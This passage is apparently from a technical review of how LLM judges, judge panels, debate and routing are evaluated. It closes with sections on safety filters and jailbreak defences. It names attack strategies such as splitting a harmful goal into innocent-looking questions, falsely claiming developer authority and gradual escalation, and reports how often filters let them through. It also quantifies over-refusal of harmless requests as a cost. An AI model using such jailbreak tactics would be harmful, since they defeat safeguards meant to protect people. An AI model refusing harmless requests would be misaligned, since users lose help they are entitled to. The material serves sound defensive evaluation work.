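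Scoring every answer twice with the full model is simpler than escalation and did better, at 77.3%. By Lail's prices, it would also cost about 1.6. The reported cost of escalation appears to leave out the eight mini scores, since those cost more than 1.0 and the one or more full-model scores for each answer cost at least another 1.0. With the mini scores included, escalation would cost about 2.8, enough for four full-model scores on every answer, which gave 79.4%. The held-out set is small, so it is uncertain how far escalation fell short, but these results give no evidence that it was worth its cost.

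The study also has no random-escalation arm. Lail could have built one from the scores he had recorded by randomly shuffling how many extra scores each answer received.

Escalating answers individually can also make the grading inconsistent. In a second version, the full model's score replaced mini's only for answers where mini's score was uncertain, so two models could grade competing answers to the same question. If one model is stricter, the answers it grades are at a disadvantage. Lail found that escalating only some of the answers rarely changed the winner. Escalating all four answers together would at least keep the grading consistent.

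### Nine different judges

A panel of different models could do better than repeated calls to one model if its members made different mistakes. To test whether they do, Kohli gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 items from MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each item, and their majority label counted as correct.

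For each judge, Kohli listed a 1 for every error and a 0 for every correct verdict. The average correlation between two judges' lists was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Shuffling each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty reduced the average correlation to 0.06, so the broad difficulty of the items explained little of the overlap in errors.

Kohli repeated the analysis on three more tests and simulated how well each panel would do if its members voted independently:

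| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would almost never have all been wrong together. No method of counting votes can recover the right answer on those items, because no judge voted for it. On other items, weaker judges that share a mistake can outvote the best one. Removing one judge improved accuracy in six of nine cases. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a standard method that estimates their reliability, closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated panel.

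Using judges from different companies did little to prevent shared mistakes. Judges from the same company had slightly more correlated errors than judges from different ones, but each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Doubtful labels could create some of this overlap. If people split almost evenly on an item and all nine judges choose the minority label, the analysis counts nine shared errors. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes.

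The comparison with the best judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because Kohli used the test labels to identify that judge. If all nine judges were equally good, picking the top scorer would inflate its score by up to about 1.7 points on SNLI and 1 point on RewardBench. The best judge led the panel by 6.5 and 2.8 points on these datasets, so those leads are probably real. On MNLI, a judge chosen on separate data might well have scored lower than the panel.

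Kohli's results are enough to conclude that the panel was poor value on the three tests where one call beat it. But Kohli did not run the best judge nine times and take a vote, so the results don't show whether nine different models are better than nine runs of the same one.

### Smaller panels, larger tests

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) used far more data and also found almost no gain from voting. It tested 16 small models, with at most 14 billion parameters each, as judges of whether another model's answer to a problem was correct. Each judge saw the reference answer and gave 64,824 verdicts.

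The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Laddha and colleagues tried all ten possible panels of three from the top five judges. The best panel scored 89.61%, a gain of 0.06 points, or about 39 verdicts. They chose that panel by its score on the same data, so even this gain may be luck. The worst panel scored 88.82%, below Phi-4 alone.

Panels look slightly better when the measure is consistency. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare every pair of six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. They counted a pair as inconsistent when swapping the order changed which answer the judge preferred.

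They used two sets of answers. The easy set came from six models of widely different ability, while the hard set came from a single model, so its answers were much closer in quality.

| Panel of three | Inconsistent pairs, easy set | Inconsistent pairs, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger models: best member alone | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Stronger models: panel | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Weaker models: best member alone | 13.3% | 41.5% |
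| Weaker models: panel | 11.6% | 40.0% |

The panels made three calls for every one the best member made alone. Without comparing the panels to a vote over three runs of that member, we can't credit the small improvement to using different models.

### Judges that debate

Laddha and colleagues also had three agents give verdicts, criticize one another and revise for up to five rounds. No debate beat its strongest member working alone. The best debate among copies of Phi-4-mini scored 86.92%, against 87.61% for one copy, and the best among copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04%, against 87.81%. The best debate between different models scored 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member.

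Those single judges reasoned at length before answering. Phi-4-mini scored even higher, 88.22%, when it had only ten tokens for its verdict. The lack of a matched-compute control matters little here because the debate did worse than a single call, so there is no gain that extra compute could explain.

Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the agents little to discuss, and that a confident wrong verdict can spread. They could test this by comparing the final result with a vote on the first-round verdicts, which the agents give before reading each other's answers. If that vote scored higher, the exchange would be making the result worse.

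Feng and colleagues tested ChatEval, a debate method in which copies of one model play different characters. With Qwen3-4B, debate raised the share of inconsistent pairs from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easy set and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the hard set. With the larger Qwen3-30B, debate raised the share from 18.0% to 26.1% on the easy set but lowered it from 64.9% to 51.8% on the hard set.

That one favorable result depends on an unusually weak baseline. In their main results, Feng and colleagues report 41.3% inconsistent pairs for the same model on the hard set, which is better than the debate's rate.

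The agents also played a critic, a psychologist and a scientist. Ferreira and colleagues found that giving debaters characters can lower accuracy by itself, so the exchange may not be the only cause of the inconsistency. Feng and colleagues tried using fewer rounds, having the agents speak simultaneously, and replacing the psychologist with a member of the public. All these versions still did worse than the judge without debate, but they all kept some characters.

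### Short verdicts and long ones

A judge can also use extra compute to reason before its verdict, but this didn't reliably help in *SLMJury*. Thirteen judges gave verdicts under both a 10-token and an 8,192-token limit. Eight did better with the short limit on mathematics, and eight did better with the long limit on general reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, the long limit raised accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to.

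The mathematics result may have more to do with the prompt's instructions than its length. The short prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer, which is all the scoring program checked. A judge that reasoned at length might reject a solution with faulty steps and a correct final answer, and the program would mark that verdict wrong. Testing a long prompt with the same instruction would separate the two explanations.

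If the pattern holds, a developer could use short verdicts for mathematics and long ones for pronouns, without a router that picks the length for each item.

### Copies, complements and specialists

*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* describes a method for deciding which judges to call. It starts with a set of labeled examples and adds a judge only if that judge improves predictions on separate examples, given the verdicts already available. The method distinguishes three roles:

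- A *copy* adds nothing once the other verdicts are known.
- A *complement* improves predictions across the whole test.
- A *specialist* helps only on one kind of item.

The resulting policy calls complements for every item, calls specialists only for their own kind of item, and never calls copies. It stops adding judges when no remaining judge would reduce the error by more than a set threshold. Even a good judge can be a copy, because a judge's role depends on which others are already on the panel.

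One test of the method added four exact duplicates of a judge to a pool of seven. The policy's choices and results stayed the same. A rival system that called all the judges and weighted them by estimated reliability did much worse with the duplicates, because it counted the same opinion several times. Its average squared error on LLMBar rose from 0.206 to 0.286.

LLMBar contains pairs of answers, many of which include a bad answer designed to look appealing. The policy had its clearest success there:

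| System on LLMBar | Accuracy | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 68.2% | 1.0 |
| All seven judges | 66.9% | 7.0 |
| Policy | 73.3% | 3.5 |
| Policy with a higher threshold | 74.4% | 2.0 |

The best judge is a fair baseline because the researchers chose it on validation data. They also compared the policy with panels of similar size, learned combinations of all seven verdicts, and a cascade that called more judges when confidence was low. One of the learned combinations had a slightly lower error than the policy in the table's third row (0.180 versus 0.188) but made twice as many calls. The best panel of similar size had an error of 0.197 but made only 2.5 calls per item, so that comparison doesn't quite match compute.

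None of these comparisons used random routing, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from matching specialists to the right items and how much came from having a better set of judges.

Some of the routing seems to have been unhelpful. Raising the threshold eliminated more than a third of the calls and improved accuracy. When the researchers repeated the analysis on ten random splits, even the specialist assignments they highlight appeared in only five or six. A fixed pair of judges would therefore be an important baseline, and *RouteAudit* shows how to include every such subset.

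The routes on LLMBar also relied on the benchmark's labels for ordinary and adversarial pairs. A company's incoming comparisons have no such labels, so the company may not get this part of the gain unless it can detect adversarial pairs.

Elsewhere, the policy often selected a single judge instead of routing, including on a large set of human preferences and a test of summaries. On competition mathematics, it scored 92.0% with 1.7 calls per item, compared with 93.1% when all five available judges were called.

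### Rotating judges

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, did include random assignment. Their aim was to measure a model's average score on a benchmark as reliably as possible, given that some judges are stricter than others. Suppose there are five judges and the budget allows five judge calls per question. The experimenters could:

- generate one response and have all five judges score it,
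- generate five responses and draw a judge at random for each, or
- generate five responses and rotate through the judges, so that each scores one.

Let g be the variance between responses to the same question, j the variance between the judges' average strictness, and e the remaining noise. Apart from the effect of which questions are on the test, the variance of the average score is proportional to:

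all five judges: 5g + e

random judge: g + j + e

rotation: g + e

The first option uses only one response per question, so it has the most noise from generation. Random assignment uses five responses but may use strict judges more often than lenient ones. Rotation avoids both problems. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Zhu and colleagues estimated g at 0.266, j at 0.947 and e at 1.486, which gives totals of 2.82 for the first option, 2.70 for random assignment and 1.75 for rotation. Rotation therefore reduces the variance by about 35% compared with random assignment, with no extra judge calls.

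Rotation's advantage comes entirely from using every judge equally often, not from matching judges to the items they are good at. Under the same assumptions, a random shuffle with equal counts would remove the differences in strictness just as well, which is another reason to shuffle routes in a control instead of drawing each one separately.

Zhu and colleagues measure strictness relative to the average of the five judges. If all five overrate long answers, rotating the judges doesn't remove that bias. Kohli's results suggest that shared mistakes are common. A stable average score also doesn't mean that the individual verdicts are right.

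Rotating judges would be a problem if it sent competing answers to different judges, because the gap between the judges' scores could easily decide which answer wins. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own responses an average score of 8.02 out of 10, while GPT-5.2 gave Qwen's responses an average of 6.10.

### When agreement rises but choices do not improve

Developers often use a judge to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt, a method called *best-of-n*. They may evaluate that judge by how closely its scores agree with human scores across a whole test, but a judge can do very well on this measure and still be useless for choosing between answers to the same prompt.

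Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, with two answers to each. People give the answers to easy prompts 8 and 9 points, and the answers to hard prompts 2 and 3. Two judges score them:

| Answer | Human score | Judge one | Judge two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, worse answer | 8 | 8.5 | 5 |
| Easy prompt, better answer | 9 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Hard prompt, worse answer | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
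| Hard prompt, better answer | 3 | 2.5 | 6 |

Judge one's scores have a correlation of 0.99 with the human scores, but it does no better than chance at picking the better answer to a prompt. Judge two picks the better answer every time, even though its scores have a correlation of just 0.16 with the human scores.

The reason is that, as with routers on mixed datasets, the covariance between a judge's scores and human scores comes partly from differences between prompts and partly from differences between answers to the same prompt. Only the second part can help best-of-n. If a new rubric or an extra call only makes the judge give lower scores to all answers on hard prompts, where answers are usually poor, its overall agreement with human scores rises but it still picks the same answers.

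One measure in *SLMJury* has this limitation. Laddha and colleagues compared small judges' scores for 80 conversations with scores from much larger models. The correlation was 0.57 for Phi-4-Reasoning and 0.21 for Phi-4. Each comparison used one model's responses at a time, so it never included two answers to the same question. We therefore can't infer from these correlations which judge would be better at choosing between answers. Lail's accuracy figures don't have this problem because the judge ranks four answers to the same question.

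Best-of-n usually compares answers from a single model, as Feng and colleagues' hard set does. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, their most consistent judge, gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.0% of those pairs, compared with 7.2% on the easy set. When different annotators saw the two orders of a pair, their verdicts were inconsistent on 33.2% of hard pairs, so human labels for such close choices are also very noisy.

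Consistency can be similarly misleading, because a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and often wrong. Feng and colleagues reduced inconsistency by 16.1% by having judges write a rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers. Across 13 models, the more consistent judges tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but this doesn't show that making one judge more consistent would make it more accurate.

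The rubric experiment also needs a random-content arm, in which the judge gets a rubric written for another question. Feng and colleagues think the rubric helped by keeping the judge's standards the same from pair to pair. An unrelated rubric would also do that, so it might improve consistency without improving any of the judge's choices.

To find out whether a change helps best-of-n, experimenters can measure how much of the possible improvement the judge achieves:

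share of possible gain = (quality of chosen answers − average quality) / (quality of best answers − average quality)

In the example, all the answers average 5.5 and the better answers average 6.0. Judge one's choices average 5.5, so its share is zero, while judge two's average 6.0, so its share is 100%. The same calculation works for every arm of a judge experiment, including the random rubrics and the matched vote, as long as the test has at least two answers to each prompt and trustworthy scores for them.

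## What do the controls show about safety filters?

A safety filter can err by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one. The share of harmless requests it blocks is its *false-alarm rate*. Any filter can catch more harmful requests by blocking more requests overall, so a fair control has to match the pipeline's false-alarm rate as well as its compute.

### Two checks are stricter than one

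Suppose a check catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. A second check with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, is added, and the pipeline blocks a request if either check flags it. A harmful request now gets through only if both checks miss it, so the pipeline catches 1 − 0.2² = 96% of harmful requests, but it also wrongly blocks 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of harmless ones.

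If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, the second check catches 16 more of them and blocks about 470 more harmless ones. About one in 30 of the extra blocks stops a harmful request. Four such checks would catch 99.8% of harmful requests and wrongly block 18.5% of harmless ones.

Evaluations of safety filters often measure only how well they stop attacks. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys measured attacks only by their success rate. A filter that blocks every request would score perfectly on that measure. Xu and colleagues also measure how well the defended model does on ordinary tasks and how much extra computation the defense uses. But scores on ordinary tasks can miss false alarms. A filter that blocks questions about how to kill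 a computer process may not affect the score on a mathematics test, so evaluations should also include harmless requests that look dangerous.

The first control for the two-check pipeline is a single check with the same false-alarm rate. Many filters score each request and block those above a threshold, so experimenters can lower the threshold until the single check also wrongly blocks 9.75% of harmless requests. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, the single check would then catch about 88% of harmful requests. About half of the pipeline's 16-point gain would therefore come from being stricter, and the rest from the second check.

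The second comparator is the same generic check run twice, which shows whether the second check needs different instructions. At temperature zero, the two runs would nearly always agree, so experimenters need a higher temperature or a paraphrased prompt. If the check gives only a label, they can run it several times and adjust the false-alarm rate by changing how many flags are needed to block a request.

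Matching false alarms also makes it possible to compare rules for combining checks. The figures below use the same bell curves, with every threshold set so that the whole system wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests:

| System | Caught, if both checks can detect the attack | Caught, if only one can |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 80% | 80% or 5%, depending on the check |
| Two checks, block if either objects | 91% | 71% |
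| Two checks, block if both object | 92% | 21% |
| Two checks, average their scores | 97% | 55% |

Blocking a request when either check flags it works well for attacks that only one check can detect. For attacks that both can detect, averaging the scores works better. Requiring both checks to flag a request catches about as many of these attacks as blocking when either one does, and it needs far fewer calls because the second check runs only on requests that the first one flags. The second check then runs on about 2,300 of the 10,000 requests, compared with about 9,700 when it must run on every request the first one passes.

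### Four gates and an untested false-alarm rate

Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Firewall*, describe a filter that blocks if any of four checks objects. They call the checks gates:

- The *intent gate* asks what the request would actually accomplish.
- The *context gate* looks for claims of authority, such as a user pretending to be the model's developer.
- The *consistency gate* reads the whole conversation for gradual escalation.
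- The *output gate* reads the protected model's response before the user sees it.

The same 8-billion-parameter model runs all four gates, usually in three or four calls per turn. Guida and colleagues chose the either-objects rule because averaging can weaken a warning from a single gate, as the right-hand column above shows.

The firewall tests used 100 direct harmful requests, 50 conversations that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions, and 50 human-written jailbreaks. Attack success is the share of attacks that obtained at least one harmful response. The last column gives the share of 120 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that each system refused.

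| System | Direct requests | Split goals | Human jailbreaks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45% | 30% | 74% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 36% | 38% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 26% | 22% | 44% | 18% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0% | 20% | 26% | 21% |
| Firewall | 1% | 2% | 14% | 8% |
| Firewall without output gate | 2% | 16% | 32% | 2% |

The firewall also refused fewer harmless prompts than Granite Guardian or ShieldGemma, so greater strictness can't explain its lead over them. However, its lead over Granite Guardian on human jailbreaks could be chance (p ≈ 0.13).

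Llama Guard is harder to compare with the firewall because it refused only 3% of the harmless prompts. A fair comparison would lower its threshold until it refused 8%, as the full firewall did. Guida and colleagues didn't do this, but they did test the firewall without its output gate. That version refused 2%, close to Llama Guard's rate, and let through 8 of the 50 split-goal attacks, while Llama Guard let through 18. The gap is unlikely to be luck (p ≈ 0.02 if we treat the two results as independent). On human jailbreaks, the firewall let through 16 and Llama Guard 19, which is no real difference. At similar false-alarm rates, the firewall has a clear advantage only on split goals.

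With 120 prompts, the 95% interval for the 8% false-alarm rate runs from about 5% to 15%. More importantly, every prompt was a single message, and the consistency gate never flags a first message because there is no earlier conversation to check, so it could not have added to the measured rate. Guida and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure false alarms in harmless conversations.

Those false alarms could add up, because the gate can raise one at every turn. If it wrongly flagged 1% of turns, independently, it would interrupt 8.6% of harmless ten-turn conversations. At 3% of turns, it would interrupt 24%.

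The firewall's lead hardly depends on this gate. Without it, attack success rose from 2% to 4% on split goals and from 14% to 16% on human jailbreaks, an increase of one conversation in each set. The gate was the first to flag 27 of the 43 human jailbreaks that the firewall blocked, but other gates would have stopped nearly all the harmful responses. The gate was also first in 48 of 50 conversations in another set, where the attacks escalate gradually. Only five of those 50 attacks succeeded without any filter, so most of the blocks there prevented no harm.

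Removing the intent gate or the context gate didn't change attack success on any of these sets. Both gates may still be useful, since other gates may block the same attacks when one is removed. In 16 further tests in which users falsely claimed authority, the firewall blocked 12 with the context gate and none without it, though Guida and colleagues wrote these tests specifically for that gate. The firewall wrongly blocked none of ten harmless messages that mentioned a role, but ten is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 20%.

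The experiment doesn't include the second comparator, a generic check repeated as often as the gates run. Here, that would mean running the same 8B model three or four times per turn with a general safety prompt, the whole conversation and any candidate response. The results therefore don't show whether the firewall's advantage comes from its four separate questions, from having several chances to flag a problem, or from reading the whole conversation.

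Prompt tuning is another possible cause. Guida and colleagues developed the gates' prompts on the first conversations in each set and did not tune the other filters. Attack success was 4% for split goals and 14% for human jailbreaks on conversations they describe as held out, so tuning may not explain much. However, they also list a held-out test of the prompts as future work.

### Debating whether a response is harmful

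Filters and safety tests both need to tell whether a response is harmful. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses debate for this. The pipeline first screens out obvious refusals, picks five safety issues relevant to the case and removes distracting text. A critic then argues that the response is unsafe, a defender answers, and after up to three rounds a judge gives a score from 1 to 10.

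They tested it on 11,100 responses that people had labeled. They measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. All the systems in this table use the same model, Qwen3-14B:

| Judge | Kappa | Cost per verdict, in hundredths of a cent |
|---|---|---|
| No debate and no preparation | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Preparation, no debate | 0.57 | 1.24 |
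| One round of debate | 0.70 | 2.87 |
| Three rounds | 0.73 | 4.13 |
| Five rounds | 0.72 | 4.66 |
| JailJudge, an earlier multi-agent judge | 0.55 | 4.30 |

The comparison with JailJudge uses the same model at nearly the same cost, so it supports the claim that this pipeline is better than JailJudge. It doesn't show that debate is a good use of the money, because a single judge with preparation scored higher than JailJudge at less than a third of the cost.

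Only the comparison between three rounds and no debate tests debate, and the three rounds cost 3.3 times as much. The same money would buy three verdicts from the judge without debate, and a vote among them might improve on its kappa of 0.57. If half the responses were harmful, that kappa would mean that 78.5% of verdicts were right without debate, and the kappa of 0.73 with debate would mean 86.7%. In the ideal case, where the three verdicts' mistakes are independent, a majority vote would be right 88.2% of the time, slightly more often than the debate.

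A real vote would do worse than that, because three verdicts from one model share many mistakes. Debate may therefore have an advantage here, but these results can't establish it. The comparison is worth running because an advantage for debate would be a notable exception. When Laddha and colleagues had small judges decide whether answers were correct, debate did worse than a single call. Debate may be better suited to judging harmfulness, since a defender can point out context that makes an alarming response harmless.

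Kappa also combines missed harm and false alarms in one number, so a badly chosen threshold can give a good judge a low kappa. Llama Guard 3 8B had a kappa of −0.01 on this test, no better than chance. Its scores may not separate these harmful responses from harmless ones, or they may be slightly higher for the harmful ones but nearly all on the same side of its threshold. Choosing the threshold on development items would distinguish these two explanations.

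Xu and colleagues use a measure that can hide mistakes more completely, comparing the attack success rate according to a judge with the rate according to people. Suppose people consider 300 of 1,000 responses harmful. A judge that misses 60 of these and wrongly flags 60 others also gives a 30% success rate, so the measure shows no disagreement despite 120 mistakes. Xu and colleagues also report agreement on individual responses and the number of tokens each judge uses, both of which are needed to compare judges fairly.

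### Is debate "not just a compute hack"?

Debate can also change the responses themselves. *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) had three models answer harmful prompts, read one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds. In one version, another model questions the debaters. In others, the debaters also have a memory of lessons from earlier unsafe answers.

Asad and colleagues write that debate is "not just a compute hack" and support this with several controls. The table gives the share of unsafe responses for two teams of three models. HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, and CoSafe contains conversations in which the harmful requests are less obvious.

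| Method | HarmBench, team 1 | HarmBench, team 2 | CoSafe, team 1 | CoSafe, team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 38.7% | 44.4% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Revising alone | 32.9% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Debate | 28.8% | 34.7% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Self-critique using written rules | 15.4% | 8.3% | 8.1% | 11.2% |
| Debate with a questioner and text memory | 15.2% | 6.4% | 3.1% | 3.4% |

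The simplest test of whether exchanging answers improves safety is to compare ordinary debate with revising alone, since neither uses a questioner, written rules or a memory. Debate lowered the share of unsafe responses by 4.1 and 2.3 points on HarmBench and by about one point or less on CoSafe. Even this comparison doesn't match token counts, because debaters also read the other models' answers.

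The benefit also varied by model. In the first team, Mistral's share of unsafe responses on HarmBench fell from 48.5% when it revised alone to 37.2% in debate, while Llama's rose from 19.1% to 21.3%. Reading safer answers may have helped Mistral, and reading less safe ones may have hurt Llama.

The main evidence for the claim about compute is a comparison with self-critique, in which a model revises its own answers using rules that people wrote. Debaters with memory had lower error rates than self-critique with the same number of calls. Without memory, the debate with a questioner did worse than self-critique on HarmBench (21.0% against 15.4% for the first team and 28.9% against 8.3% for the second) but better on CoSafe, where the written rules seem to have helped little or even done harm.

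The equal-call comparison combines the effects of exchange, the questioner and the memory. Testing exchange alone would require an arm in which models revise on their own with the same memory, and the table has no such arm. The HarmBench results suggest that good guidance matters at least as much as debating with another model.

Asad and colleagues also matched self-critique and debate on generated tokens. Self-critique used about 35% fewer tokens per turn, so they let it run for more turns. It still did worse, and the Qwen model needed up to nine revisions to approach the result of a three-round debate. This is reasonable evidence that more self-critique doesn't replace what debate provides. However, the comparison doesn't count the tokens that debaters read, and more revisions may not be the best use of the budget.

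Their last control, separate samples, is less informative than it looks because it compares average unsafe rates, which drawing more samples can't be expected to change. Five separate answers from each model in the second team were unsafe 42.7% of the time on average, compared with 42.8% for three answers and 28.9% for the debate with a questioner. More samples do raise the chance that at least one is safe. All five answers were unsafe on only 29.7% of prompts, so sampling five answers and using a perfect checker to pick a safe one would have come within a percentage point of the debate.

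Asad and colleagues rightly call this figure optimistic, because it assumes a perfect checker, which is unrealistic. Using Llama Guard to choose the answers would not be a fair test either, because it also scored the results. A different filter could choose the answers, and Llama Guard or people could score them.

Refusals also matter, because a model that refuses everything never gives an unsafe response. When Asad and colleagues added GPT-OSS-20B to a debate, it gave unsafe responses to about 1% of the harmful prompts, but it rarely engaged with the other models. Their safest version of memory is a filter that rejects prompts matching earlier failures before a model sees them. It cut the second team's rate of unsafe responses on HarmBench to 0.2%. They report that models with memory still refused few harmless questions, which is necessary for the lower rate to count as an improvement. A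 full comparison would also match the refusal rate of each competing method.

### Sending requests to a safer model

A system can also handle a risky request by routing it to a model that is more likely to respond safely. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tested such routers on recorded responses from 44 models to 393 harmful requests. For each request, the router predicts how likely each model is to respond harmfully and picks the least likely one.

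As with any router, the rival is the best fixed model, chosen on separate data. Bhatti and Vaddina compared that choice with a fixed model chosen on the test data. To imitate new kinds of misuse, they trained the router on some categories of request and tested it on others. These are the shares of harmful responses for different numbers of available models:

| Models available | Router | Fixed model chosen on training data | Fixed model chosen on test data |
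|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.3% | 23.0% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 19.5% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 13.9% | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| 44 | 8.2% | 11.3% | 0.0% |

With two models, the router looks 3.55 percentage points worse than the model chosen using test results and 0.71 points better than the one chosen using training results. A developer could make only the training-based choice. With all 44 models, no router could have beaten the test-based choice, because in each part of the test at least one model gave no harmful responses, and choosing by test results always selected such a model.

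Even the small lead over the training-chosen model has little to do with routing. The router scores each model using a mixture of two predictions:

score = λ × prediction for this request + (1 − λ) × average prediction for the model

The router picks the model with the lowest score. Its choice depends entirely on the individual request when λ is 1, and every request gets the same model when λ is 0. When Bhatti and Vaddina tuned λ on training data, they nearly always got 0. With two models, the tuned router used both in only 0.5% of cases, and with more than two it never used more than one. It had no lead in the median case, and at least 98% of its average lead came from choosing a better fixed model.

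A shuffling test helps explain why the tuning favored settings that didn't route by individual request. Bhatti and Vaddina set λ to 1, made all 44 models available and shuffled each model's predictions among the requests. The predictions no longer matched the requests, but the router could still favor models that were safer in general. Its rate of harmful responses was 1.1 points above that of the best model chosen on the test set, compared with 5.1 points above when it used the real predictions. The router therefore did better with the shuffled predictions than with the real ones.

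Poor matching may not have caused the whole 4-point difference. Shuffling predictions, unlike shuffling routes, can change how many requests each model receives, so the two routers may have used different mixes of models. The result still doesn't support routing by request on unfamiliar categories.

The predictions were better than chance at ranking *requests* by risk for one model, with an average AUC of 0.65, but the router has to rank *models* for one request. A predictor that identifies only the requests that are dangerous for every model doesn't help the router choose a model, just as an LLM judge that identifies only hard prompts doesn't help best-of-n choose an answer.

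Routing worked much better when the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests. The AUC rose to 0.86, and the router beat even the fixed model chosen using the test data by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Some of that gain may come from recognizing the category. Shuffling the router's choices within each category would test this. A company that expects familiar kinds of misuse could benefit from such a router but would have little reason to trust it against new kinds.

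The size of the comparator effect varies a lot across benchmarks and also depends on who judges harm. Choosing the fixed model on training data instead of test data made that model about 4.5 points worse on this benchmark with two models and new categories, but less than one point worse on six other safety benchmarks. Bhatti and Vaddina used the either-objects rule, counting a response as harmful if either of two LLM judges objected. With all 44 models, the difference was 11.3 points under that rule and 1.2 points when one of the judges decided alone.

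These harm rates don't count refusals of harmless requests. Among the 44 models, the one with the fewest harmful responses also refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model, so a router or developer that selects only for low harm may choose the model that refuses too much.
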